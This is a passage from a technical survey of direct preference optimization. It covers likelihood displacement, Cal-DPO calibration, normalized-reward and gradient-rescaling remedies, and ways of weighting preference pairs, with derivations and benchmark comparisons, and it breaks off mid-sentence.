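A target for the reward gap does not determine the two rewards themselves. Let $u$ and $v$ be the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred and rejected responses. The implicit rewards are $\beta u$ and $\beta v$, so the gap is $\beta(u-v)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy reaches the 8-of-10 pair's target of 1.39 if the preferred response gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 8.9. It also reaches the target if they lose 50 and 63.9 nats respectively. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, although in the second the preferred response is $e^{50}$ times less likely than under the reference policy.

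Both probabilities do fall in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* tracks the average log-probabilities of 100 pairs of dialogue responses while DPO trains GPT-2 Medium on them:

| Epoch | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247 | −259 | 12 |
| 100 | −281 | −335 | 54 |
| 1,000 | −308 | −437 | 129 |

A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more training than usual, so the fall is extreme in size, but a fall is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses drops while the training loss improves.

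### Where the lost probability goes

A pair of long responses has almost no probability to begin with, since a log-probability of −247, for example, is a probability of about $10^{-107}$. Lowering it further matters mainly because the same update also lowers the probability of many similar responses, which together can hold much of the policy's probability.

Razin and colleagues showed the shift with single-token responses. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows averages over ten prompts, measured when the preferred token's probability had fallen the most.

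| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |

They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as in the first row, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Catastrophic displacement also occurred in a more realistic test, where training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

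Some of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the policy. *MaPPO* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", citing a 2025 analysis by Ren and Sutherland. Lowering the log-probability of one token in a softmax raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. When both responses are one token long, the update for the preferred token cancels this effect. Longer responses diverge after a few tokens, and the model then predicts each one from a different context, so the preferred response's update no longer cancels the effect.

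In the simulations of *3D-Properties* (2024), the preferred responses gained probability early in training, then lost it to unseen responses. This decline came later when the rejected responses started out fairly likely, as they do when the policy generates them.

### Why the preferred response falls

Early explanations of displacement focused on the data and the training procedure. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) showed that displacement can arise when the two responses differ in only a few tokens. Other researchers blamed limited model capacity or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. The one-token experiments show that these conditions are not necessary, because each experiment used one prompt and one pair of responses, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

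A short calculation gives a more general condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for any loss on a pair as $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$, where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the strengths of the push on the preferred and the rejected response. For small steps, the log-probabilities then change at the rates

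$$\dot u = d_w\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l\,\langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \dot v = d_w\,\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - d_l\lVert s_l\rVert^2.$$

The inner product $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ measures how far a change that lowers one response also lowers the other. It is usually positive, because both responses are fluent answers to the same prompt. DPO pushes equally on both, so $d_w = d_l$, and the preferred response loses probability whenever

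$$\langle s_w, s_l\rangle > \lVert s_w\rVert^2.$$

Suppose that $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 1.2, so unit pushes give $\dot u = 1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and $\dot v = 1.2 - 2.25 = -1.05$. Both responses lose probability, yet the gap between them widens at a rate of 0.85.

Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form from the model's hidden states, the vectors from which it predicts each next token. The score is $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs with high scores are likely to cause displacement. Removing them prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred response.

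The same geometry suggests why "Yes" can gain when the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". A token's score is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state, and training moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. In an invented example with two dimensions, negation and plainness, "No" is $(1,1)$, "Never" is $(2,0)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,1)$. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(-1,1)$. Adding this difference to the hidden state lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "Yes" gains because the update penalises the strong negation that distinguishes "Never", and "Yes" has the least negation of the three.

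### When a decline is expected

A fall in the preferred responses' probability isn't always a fault. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that it should happen under the standard recipe. For any policy, the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

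which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy moves. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble its own samples, so their average log-ratio has to fall.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of four good answers a probability of 0.25, and training moves the best two to 0.4 and the others to 0.1. The policy's answers are now better on average, but the average log-ratio of the four is −0.22. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of preferred summaries fell when fine-tuning came first but stayed above zero without it. The paper warns that if all the responses in the data become less likely, the policy must favour extrapolated responses outside the data.

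Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability harms quality in their experiments on Reddit summaries. They plotted win rates against this fall, measured on held-out data. Win rates first rose as the log-probability fell, then declined after a threshold. The researchers concluded that some fall is necessary for improvement under the standard recipe. The evidence is correlational, and the fall in log-probability is roughly another measure of distance from the reference policy, so this may be the same pattern they had already found for KL divergence.

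The identity also doesn't explain the most extreme cases. It constrains an average over the reference policy's samples, whereas in the one-token experiments the model almost stopped giving an answer that it had been giving 85% of the time. A falling log-probability is therefore ambiguous evidence, and a developer has to look at which responses gain probability.

### Protecting the preferred response

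A simple remedy is to push harder on the preferred response than on the rejected one. *Smaug* introduced DPO-Positive, whose loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[u - v - \lambda\max(0,-u)\big]\Big).$$

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the extra term acts only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy. Then $u$ is negative and the bracket equals $(1+\lambda)u - v$, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is $1+\lambda$ times as large as the gradient with respect to $v$. Once $u$ reaches zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. For a pair labelled only once, it still has no finite minimiser, because lowering the probability of the rejected response always reduces the loss.

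Developers can also add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that Meta did this for its Llama models. This supervised term can also be justified as a form of pessimism, which a later section covers. Neither remedy sets specific values for the two rewards.

### Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a target for each response instead of for the gap. They call a policy's implicit reward scale calibrated if, for every prompt and response in the data,

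$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta},$$

where $r$ is the true reward. A policy can rank every pair correctly without being calibrated in this sense. Most datasets contain labels but no true rewards, so by default they set $r$ to $+\tfrac12$ for the preferred response and $-\tfrac12$ for the rejected one. The full loss is

$$-\log\sigma(u-v) + \left(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(v + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

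Writing $g = u - v$ for the gap in nats, the two squares can be rearranged as

$$\frac12\left(g - \frac1\beta\right)^2 + \frac12\,(u+v)^2.$$

The calibration term is thus an IPO-style loss on the gap between the two log-ratios, with twice IPO's usual target, plus a penalty that keeps the log-ratios centred on zero. This penalty, which DPO and IPO lack, grows when both responses lose probability together.

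For a single pair whose log-ratios can move freely, the minimum has $v = -u$. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero then gives

$$g = \frac1\beta + \frac{1}{1+e^g}.$$

The last term comes from the gradient of the logistic loss, which is never zero at a finite gap, so it keeps the gap slightly above the calibration target.

| Beta | Target for $g$ (nats) | Solution (nats) | Reward gap, including beta | Share it implies |
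|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Cal-DPO therefore stops the gap from growing without limit, even on a pair with one label. The gap stops growing at the same value for every pair, however strong the preference, as it does in cDPO with a constant soft label. A later section discusses how such fixed targets affect strong preferences.

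### Two scales in one loss

The preference term of Cal-DPO omits $\beta$, while the calibration term divides by it. This mismatch is easy to miss with yes-or-no labels, because widening the gap $g$ always lowers the preference term, but it becomes clear with soft labels. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, the preference term is lowest at $g = 1.39$ nats for every $\beta$. Calibrating to the true rewards requires a gap of $1.39/\beta$ nats, which is 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. The two targets agree only when $\beta = 1$ or annotators split evenly.

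The logistic term has little practical effect because its slope never exceeds 1, so the term can move the resting point by at most 1 nat. In the example, the gap settles at 13.7 nats, close to what calibration requires.

The choice of $\beta$ matters much more. Xiao and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 0.1 and typically used 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 and −500 nats. A preferred response that starts with a log-probability of −247 nats, like the average one in the GPT-2 experiment, can gain at most 247 nats because its probability can't exceed 1. For responses of ordinary length, the policy can't reach the target, so the implicit rewards can't be calibrated as the definition requires.

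At that setting, the loss mostly widens the gap. If the preferred response has lost 20 nats and the rejected one 40, the calibration term pushes the preferred response up with strength 1,040 and the rejected one down with strength 920, whereas DPO would push both with equal strength. The 13% difference favours the preferred response and grows as the two fall further, but it is a much weaker safeguard than a target the policy could reach.

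Even reachable targets can conflict. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, log-ratios of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ would require probabilities of 0.82 and 0.30, which sum to 1.13. The definition leaves out the normalising constant $\log Z(x)$ that separates rewards from log-ratios in the DPO derivation. It can therefore hold for all responses only if the rewards have a zero point that makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1, which the default rewards don't ensure.

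### What the theorems establish

Xiao and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the loss that averages over the reference policy's responses and uses the true rewards. Their first theorem shows that minimising the preference term is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal RLHF policy. Unlike the gradient from plain imitation of good responses, the gradient of this term also pushes down the probability of bad responses.

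The second theorem states that the complete Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the divergence that RLHF minimises. Lowering the loss would then also control the RLHF objective, but the bound fails in a simple case. Suppose all rewards are zero, so that $\pi^*$ equals the reference policy, and the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. For a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 nats, but the Cal-DPO loss is only 1.20.

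The proof wrongly replaces a sum of squared errors over all responses with an average over the reference policy's responses. That average gives almost no weight to a response that the reference policy rarely produces, even if the trained policy produces it half the time. Over-optimisation is most dangerous for such responses. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that Cal-DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF with enough data and capacity. This is correct if the rewards have the zero point described above, but not in general.

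### Cal-DPO on benchmarks

The experimental results are better than the theory. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tested it on seven benchmarks. The table shows four of them. CPO combines a preference loss with a supervised term.

| Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (ARC) |
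|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 61.3 |
| IPO | 11.5 | 27.1 | 1.3 | 60.8 |
| SLiC | 12.5 | 33.7 | 1.4 | 55.4 |
| CPO | 13.3 | 33.1 | 2.2 | 57.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.7 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 63.2 |

DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 6 points, while Cal-DPO raised it by almost 7. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so lowering the probability of a preferred solution is likely to reduce accuracy. The comparison between Cal-DPO and SLiC is less clear, because a difference of 1.1 points on GSM8K is within the test's sampling error.

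The gains were smaller in tasks where GPT-4 judged the responses. Cal-DPO won 59.4% of comparisons against the preferred summaries in the Reddit dataset, compared with 58.8% for DPO-Positive and 57.6% for DPO. On dialogue, it won 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for DPO-Positive and 59.4% for DPO. During training, the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO, so the method changed the reward levels as intended. Adding the calibration term to IPO and SLiC improved those methods too.

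In a less favourable outside comparison, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and found that its own method, which uses difficult pairs for supervised training, beat both Cal-DPO and DPO with a likelihood term.

### Normalised rewards

A method can protect the levels without assigning a reward to each response. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two responses near its starting value:

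$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without this adjustment, the more probable response would dominate the sum. In the GPT-2 example, the average preferred response is about $e^{11.7}$, or 120,000, times as likely as the rejected one.

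Im and colleagues illustrate the idea with three responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only label marks B as preferred to A. If the policy keeps the combined probability of A and B at 0.7, it can learn the preference while C stays at 0.3. At $\beta = 1$, for instance, a reward gap of 1.39 between B and A gives B a probability of 0.525 and A a probability of 0.175.

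The penalty restrains the level but barely restrains the reward gap. The policy could move B to 0.7 and A to zero without incurring any penalty, which would make the gap infinite. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. With DPO, raising $\lambda$ fourfold, from 0.025 to 0.1, reduced the average gap by only 8% to 11%. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy, it reduced the gap by 5% and 11% on two models and by 33% on a third, whose gap was already small. The penalty therefore has to be combined with another method if the gap is to stop at its target.

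They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. N-DPO adds the penalty to DPO and divides the log-ratios by length. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, followed by the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
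| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

N-DPO had the highest win rate on all three models and lost less general ability than DPO. The relative gain over DPO on Llama is 15%, although the paper reports a gain above 20%.

Much of the improvement may come from dividing by length. In a separate ablation, adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO raised the win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. N-DPO's scores differ by 1.9 to 4.4 points between the ablation and the main results, so the penalty's contribution is no larger than the variation between the two sets of runs. The penalty also did little for SimPO. The win rate fell slightly on Mistral and Llama and rose on OLMo, where general ability dropped by 4.8 points.

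### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im and colleagues also measured how displacement spreads over the tokens of a response. Under DPO, most of Llama's token log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats. The decline was similarly concentrated in Mistral, where 4.9% of 58,655 tokens lost more than 2 nats, with an average loss of 4.1. These tokens account for roughly two thirds of the total net decline, while the rest lost 0.1 nats on average.

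This helps explain how displacement can occur while output improves. A response can become $e^{10}$ times less likely because the policy now avoids one word in it, while the rest remains as likely as before. Many of the affected tokens were full stops, line breaks and common words, which suggests that the displacement is often harmless, although a single token can also turn a refusal into compliance.

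On Llama, the penalty kept the preferred responses' probability nearly constant and made extreme losses rarer. On Mistral and OLMo, the average token lost more log-probability under N-DPO than under DPO (0.48 nats against 0.30 on Mistral, and 0.38 against 0.16 on OLMo). The worst losses also grew on Mistral. N-DPO's learning rate, selected by hyperparameter search, was about three times DPO's, and the larger updates may have outweighed the penalty.

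### Rescaling the gradients

Chen and colleagues leave the loss alone and change how strongly it pushes on each response. From the two rate equations above, with $\rho$ as the cosine of the angle between $s_w$ and $s_l$, the preferred response holds or gains probability while the rejected one holds or loses it if

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac1\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert}.$$

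They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain. The band narrows as the responses become more alike, and closes at $\rho = 1$. In the earlier example it runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low.

Reward calibration moves the ratio to $\lVert s_l\rVert/\lVert s_w\rVert$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. For DPO, it multiplies the push on the preferred response by the square root of this target ratio and divides the push on the rejected response by the same amount. In the example, the ratio becomes 1.5. The preferred response now gains at a rate of 0.24 and the rejected one loses at 0.37, so the gap widens at 0.61 instead of 0.85.

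Despite its name, the method does not set a target size for either reward. It slows the growth of the gap between the rewards in this example, but with one label per pair the gap can still grow forever. When labels on a pair disagree, exact rescaling leaves the balance point at the log-odds, because each response receives the same factor whether a label prefers or rejects it, and the opposing pushes therefore cancel at the same gap as before.

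Exact gradient norms would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from the last layer and smooth them over training steps. This lengthened training on Mistral 7B from about 11 hours to 11.4. The rescaled runs more often preserved the preferred responses while suppressing the rejected ones, across several losses and model sizes.

The benchmark gains were large only where the original run had failed. On Mistral 7B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO and from 16.5 to 36.3 for DDRO, a loss with separate terms for the two responses. For the other five losses, the change was between −0.05 and +0.39 points. On Qwen2.5 7B, the change ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points.

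The failed DPO run scored 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing would achieve, yet it scored 37.6% on GSM8K, as high as the runs that did not fail. Its scores on three benchmarks also match those of the failed DDRO run to two decimal places, which suggests a problem in the evaluation. DPO's 12-point gain is therefore weak evidence that displacement had ruined the model. The results on the smaller Pythia 2.8B are more plausible. Rescaling raised DPO's ARC score on that model from 34.0% to 37.1%.

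Researchers are also looking for losses that avoid displacement by design. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of drift and examines when training remains tractable and stable.

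## Weighting preference pairs in the loss

The losses in the last two sections change where a pair's loss has its minimum, or how strongly it changes each response's probability. Developers can also keep the same loss function and multiply each pair's loss by a weight, so that some pairs count more than others.

A pair's weight can reflect the strength of the preference, because a strong preference justifies a larger update than a slight one. It can also reflect how reliable the label is, since annotators may make mistakes. Or it can reflect relevance, since a comparison between two responses that the current policy almost never produces has little bearing on what users will see. These criteria can conflict when an annotator strongly prefers one of two responses that the policy has stopped producing, because the pair would get a large weight for strength but a small one for relevance.

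### What a weight does to the reward gap

Take one pair with a single label and multiply its loss by a weight $w > 0$. The slope of the loss is now $-w\,\sigma(-m)$, which is still negative at every finite gap $m$. In the time units of the earlier one-pair calculation, the gap follows

$$m + e^m - 1 = wt.$$

With a weight of 0.1, the gap passes the 8-of-10 pair's target of 1.39 at time 44 instead of 4.4, and at time 152 it is 2.6 instead of 5. Late in training, when the gap is large, it is close to $\log t + \log w$, so a tenfold cut in the weight lowers it by only about 2.3.

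The result also covers weights that change during training, provided that each gradient step treats the weight as a constant. The time needed to reach a gap $M$ is

$$\int_0^M \frac{1+e^m}{w(m)}\,dm,$$

which is finite as long as the weight stays above some positive minimum on the way there. The gap therefore passes every finite size, including its target. A positive weight can delay the overshoot but not prevent it.

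Weights still affect the final gaps when training stops early. In the earlier section, stopping at time 4.4 left all three pairs, with true preference probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, at a gap of 1.39. Weights of 0.21, 1 and 2.3 would bring each pair to its own target at that time. But a developer who knew the probabilities well enough to choose these weights could instead use the probabilities as soft labels, and training would then settle at the targets without early stopping.

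Weights also matter when pairs share parameters. Suppose again that a model cannot tell ten pairs apart, and that annotators chose the short answer in eight and the long one in two. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights on the two kinds of label, and $p$ the share of labels for the short answer. The pushes balance when $p\,w_A\,\sigma(-m) = (1-p)\,w_B\,\sigma(m)$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

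If every label has the same weight, the weights cancel and the gap stays at $\log(8/2)$, or 1.39. If the two labels for the long answer have a weight of 3 and the other eight have a weight of 1, the gap settles at $\log(8/6)$, or 0.29.

The same formula shows when a weighted fit still estimates Bradley-Terry rewards. A weight that depends only on the prompt and the two responses is the same whichever response wins, so the minimum stays at the log-odds. If the model is too inflexible to fit every pair, such a weight determines which pairs it fits best. If the weight depends on the label, the minimum moves by $\log(w_A/w_B)$, so the fitted reward gaps no longer equal the log-odds of the preferences.

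### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, derive a weight from a soft label $c$ for the preference of $y_1$ over $y_2$. They order each pair so that $c$ is at least one half. In the DPO loss, they replace the probability of the preferred response with a geometric average of both probabilities, and do the same in mirror image for the rejected response:

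$$\pi(y_1) \to \pi(y_1)^{c}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-c}, \qquad \pi(y_2) \to \pi(y_1)^{1-c}\,\pi(y_2)^{c}.$$

These averages need normalising constants, which the method treats as fixed and ignores. After taking logarithms, the difference between the two averages is

$$\big[c-(1-c)\big]\log\pi(y_1) + \big[(1-c)-c\big]\log\pi(y_2) = (2c-1)\big[\log\pi(y_1)-\log\pi(y_2)\big].$$

The reference policy's probabilities change in the same way, so the whole reward gap is multiplied by $2c-1$ and the loss becomes

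$$-\log\sigma\big((2c-1)\,m\big).$$

This is DPO when $c = 1$, but when $c = 0.5$ the factor is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. The table compares how strongly three losses push towards a wider gap for a pair with a soft label of 0.8.

| Loss | Push | At gap 0 | At 1.39 | At 3 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| cDPO | $c-\sigma(m)$ | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
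| Geometric averaging | $(2c-1)\,\sigma(-(2c-1)m)$ | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

cDPO pulls the gap back once it exceeds 1.39. Geometric averaging never does, so its minimum is at infinity for every soft label above one half. It is also not a pure weight, because the factor appears inside the logistic function as well as in front of it. The inner factor makes the push fade more slowly, and beyond a gap of about 1.6 geometric averaging pushes this pair harder than DPO does.

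Writing $a$ for $2c-1$, the gap on an isolated pair follows $am + e^{am} - 1 = a^2t$. Applied to the three pairs above, with accurate soft labels and the same $\beta$, this gives the following gaps:

| True share | Target gap | DPO, time 4.4 | Geometric, time 4.4 | DPO, time 29 | Geometric, time 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
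| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

At time 4.4, geometric averaging fits the weak preference almost exactly and puts the three gaps in the correct order. By time 29, all three gaps have overshot, two of them by more than under DPO. Geometric averaging needs early stopping as much as DPO does, but benefits more from it.

Furuta and colleagues argue that cDPO's finite target can be a disadvantage. They illustrate this with a bandit problem in which a policy chooses among 100 actions and the reward rises linearly with the action's number. They drew 500,000 training examples from a distribution with peaks at actions 20 and 70, labelled pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, and fitted a reward with each loss. They then computed each policy exactly, as the data distribution times the exponential of the fitted reward. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action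 was in a low-reward region where the data had a peak. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to high-reward actions.

The paper calls this a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, because greedy decoding follows the most likely output. But with accurate rewards, the cDPO policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective at $\beta = 1$, and a lower $\beta$ would also have moved it towards higher rewards. If the preferred action in each pair is always the better one, as the paper's convention implies, the labels form a consistent ranking and neither DPO nor geometric averaging has a finite minimum. Both methods did well here because they exaggerated the differences between rewards that were already in the right order.

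The language-model experiments used PaLM 2-XS as the policy. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. The researchers converted its probabilities for choosing each of two responses into $c$, averaging over both orders of presentation. In the standard datasets, most of these labels were close to 0.5 or above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs with more moderate labels, including about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each trained model's response to a stronger model's.

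| Task and opponent | DPO | cDPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue, PaLM 2-L | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans, PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

The gains over DPO are consistent and recurred on plans with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Still, the judge also produced the training labels, and each result comes from a single training run. The comparison with cDPO is less fair than the one with DPO. On plans, DPO did best at $\beta = 0.1$ and geometric averaging at 0.3, while cDPO used DPO's value. Since cDPO stops at a fixed reward gap, a lower $\beta$ would have let its policy move further.

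DPO's implicit rewards picked the better plan in 94% of test pairs that resembled the training data, but in only 62% of pairs with responses from GPT-4 and 66% of pairs with responses from GPT-3.5. cDPO estimated preferences most accurately on average, even though its plans had the lowest win rate.

Furuta and colleagues also plotted the reward gap during training on plans and harmless dialogue. DPO sharply lowered the log-ratios of both responses and the gap grew quickly, while geometric averaging kept the growth moderate. The curves compare the losses with one another, not with the log-odds of the soft labels, so they show that geometric averaging limited the gap relative to DPO but not that any gap was the right size. The researchers also chose among late checkpoints by win rate, which suits a loss whose results peak before it overshoots.

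They extended the idea to IPO with a loss that keeps the target gap at ½ and multiplies the squared error by $(2c-1)^2$, so this factor is a true weight. Substituting the averages directly would have changed the target to $\tfrac12/(2c-1)$, or 2.5 at $c = 0.6$, giving weaker preferences larger targets.

### Scaling the loss by the strength of preference

People can also supply the weights directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators per pair whether one response was slightly better, better or much better, and coded the strength $k$ as 1, 2 or 3. They compared three losses for training a reward model:

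$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad -\log\sigma(m-k), \qquad -k\log\sigma(m).$$

The three losses are the regular Bradley-Terry loss, a margin loss of the kind discussed earlier, and a new scaled loss. The scaled loss multiplies a pair's loss by $k$, which has the same effect as repeating the pair $k$ times in the dataset.

With one label per pair, the regular, scaled and margin losses all lack a finite minimum, but the margin loss widens the gap much faster for strong preferences. For a pair rated 3, the gap reaches 5 at time 12 under the margin loss, 51 under the scaled loss and 152 under the regular loss. Late in training, the gap is larger than under the regular loss by 3 with the margin and by $\log 3$, or 1.1, with the scaling.

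The table shows reward-model accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, for models trained from scratch and models first trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The last two columns show benchmark scores for policies trained with the DPO version of each loss.

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after ratings | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
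| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Scaling improved the reward models by about 1 point in both settings. The differences between the DPO policies are smaller than the benchmarks' sampling error, which is about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. The best policy in the paper, trained by reinforcement learning against a scaled reward model, scored 85.0 on Arena Hard.

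RewardBench tests only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, so it cannot detect overshoot. Wang and colleagues' data preparation makes overshoot more likely. They merged each pair's ratings into one, dropped the 10% of tasks with widely spread ratings, and then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. These steps removed unreliable pairs, but also most of the disagreement that would have kept the reward gaps finite.

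### Margin Adaptive DPO

In the scaled loss, the weight belongs to the pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes it depend on the label, and uses this to choose where the minimum lies. Training a reward model comes first. Let $h$ be its gap in favour of the labelled winner, so that $h$ is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. The DPO loss on the pair then has the weight

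$$w(h) = \begin{cases}\sigma(\gamma h)/\sigma(h) & \text{if } h > -\tau,\\ 1 & \text{if } h \le -\tau.\end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ depends on the size of $h$:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + \frac{\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min}}{1+\frac{\gamma_{\max}-1}{1-\gamma_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}.$$

The weight is above 1 for pairs with a gap smaller than the threshold $\tau$, equal to 1 at the threshold, and below 1 beyond it. The constant $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight changes.

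Suppose the reward model is correct, so that a share $\sigma(h)$ of annotators prefer A. Multiplying this share by the weight on their labels gives $\sigma(\gamma h)$, and the labels for B similarly total $\sigma(-\gamma h)$. The gap therefore settles at $\gamma h$. The method is designed to give close preferences gaps above their log-odds and clear preferences gaps below them. For a pair with a 60% majority and $\gamma = 3$, the gap settles at 1.22, the log-odds of a 77% majority, instead of 0.41.

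For clear preferences, the second line of the weight formula defeats the purpose. Without it, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model could have an enormous weight: with $h = -10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it would be 147. Setting such weights to 1 prevents this, but the cut-off starts at exactly the size of gap where $\gamma$ falls below 1. Take $\tau = 2$, a true gap of 3 and $\gamma = 0.5$. The labels for A now total $\sigma(1.5)$ and those for B total $\sigma(-3)$, so the gap settles at

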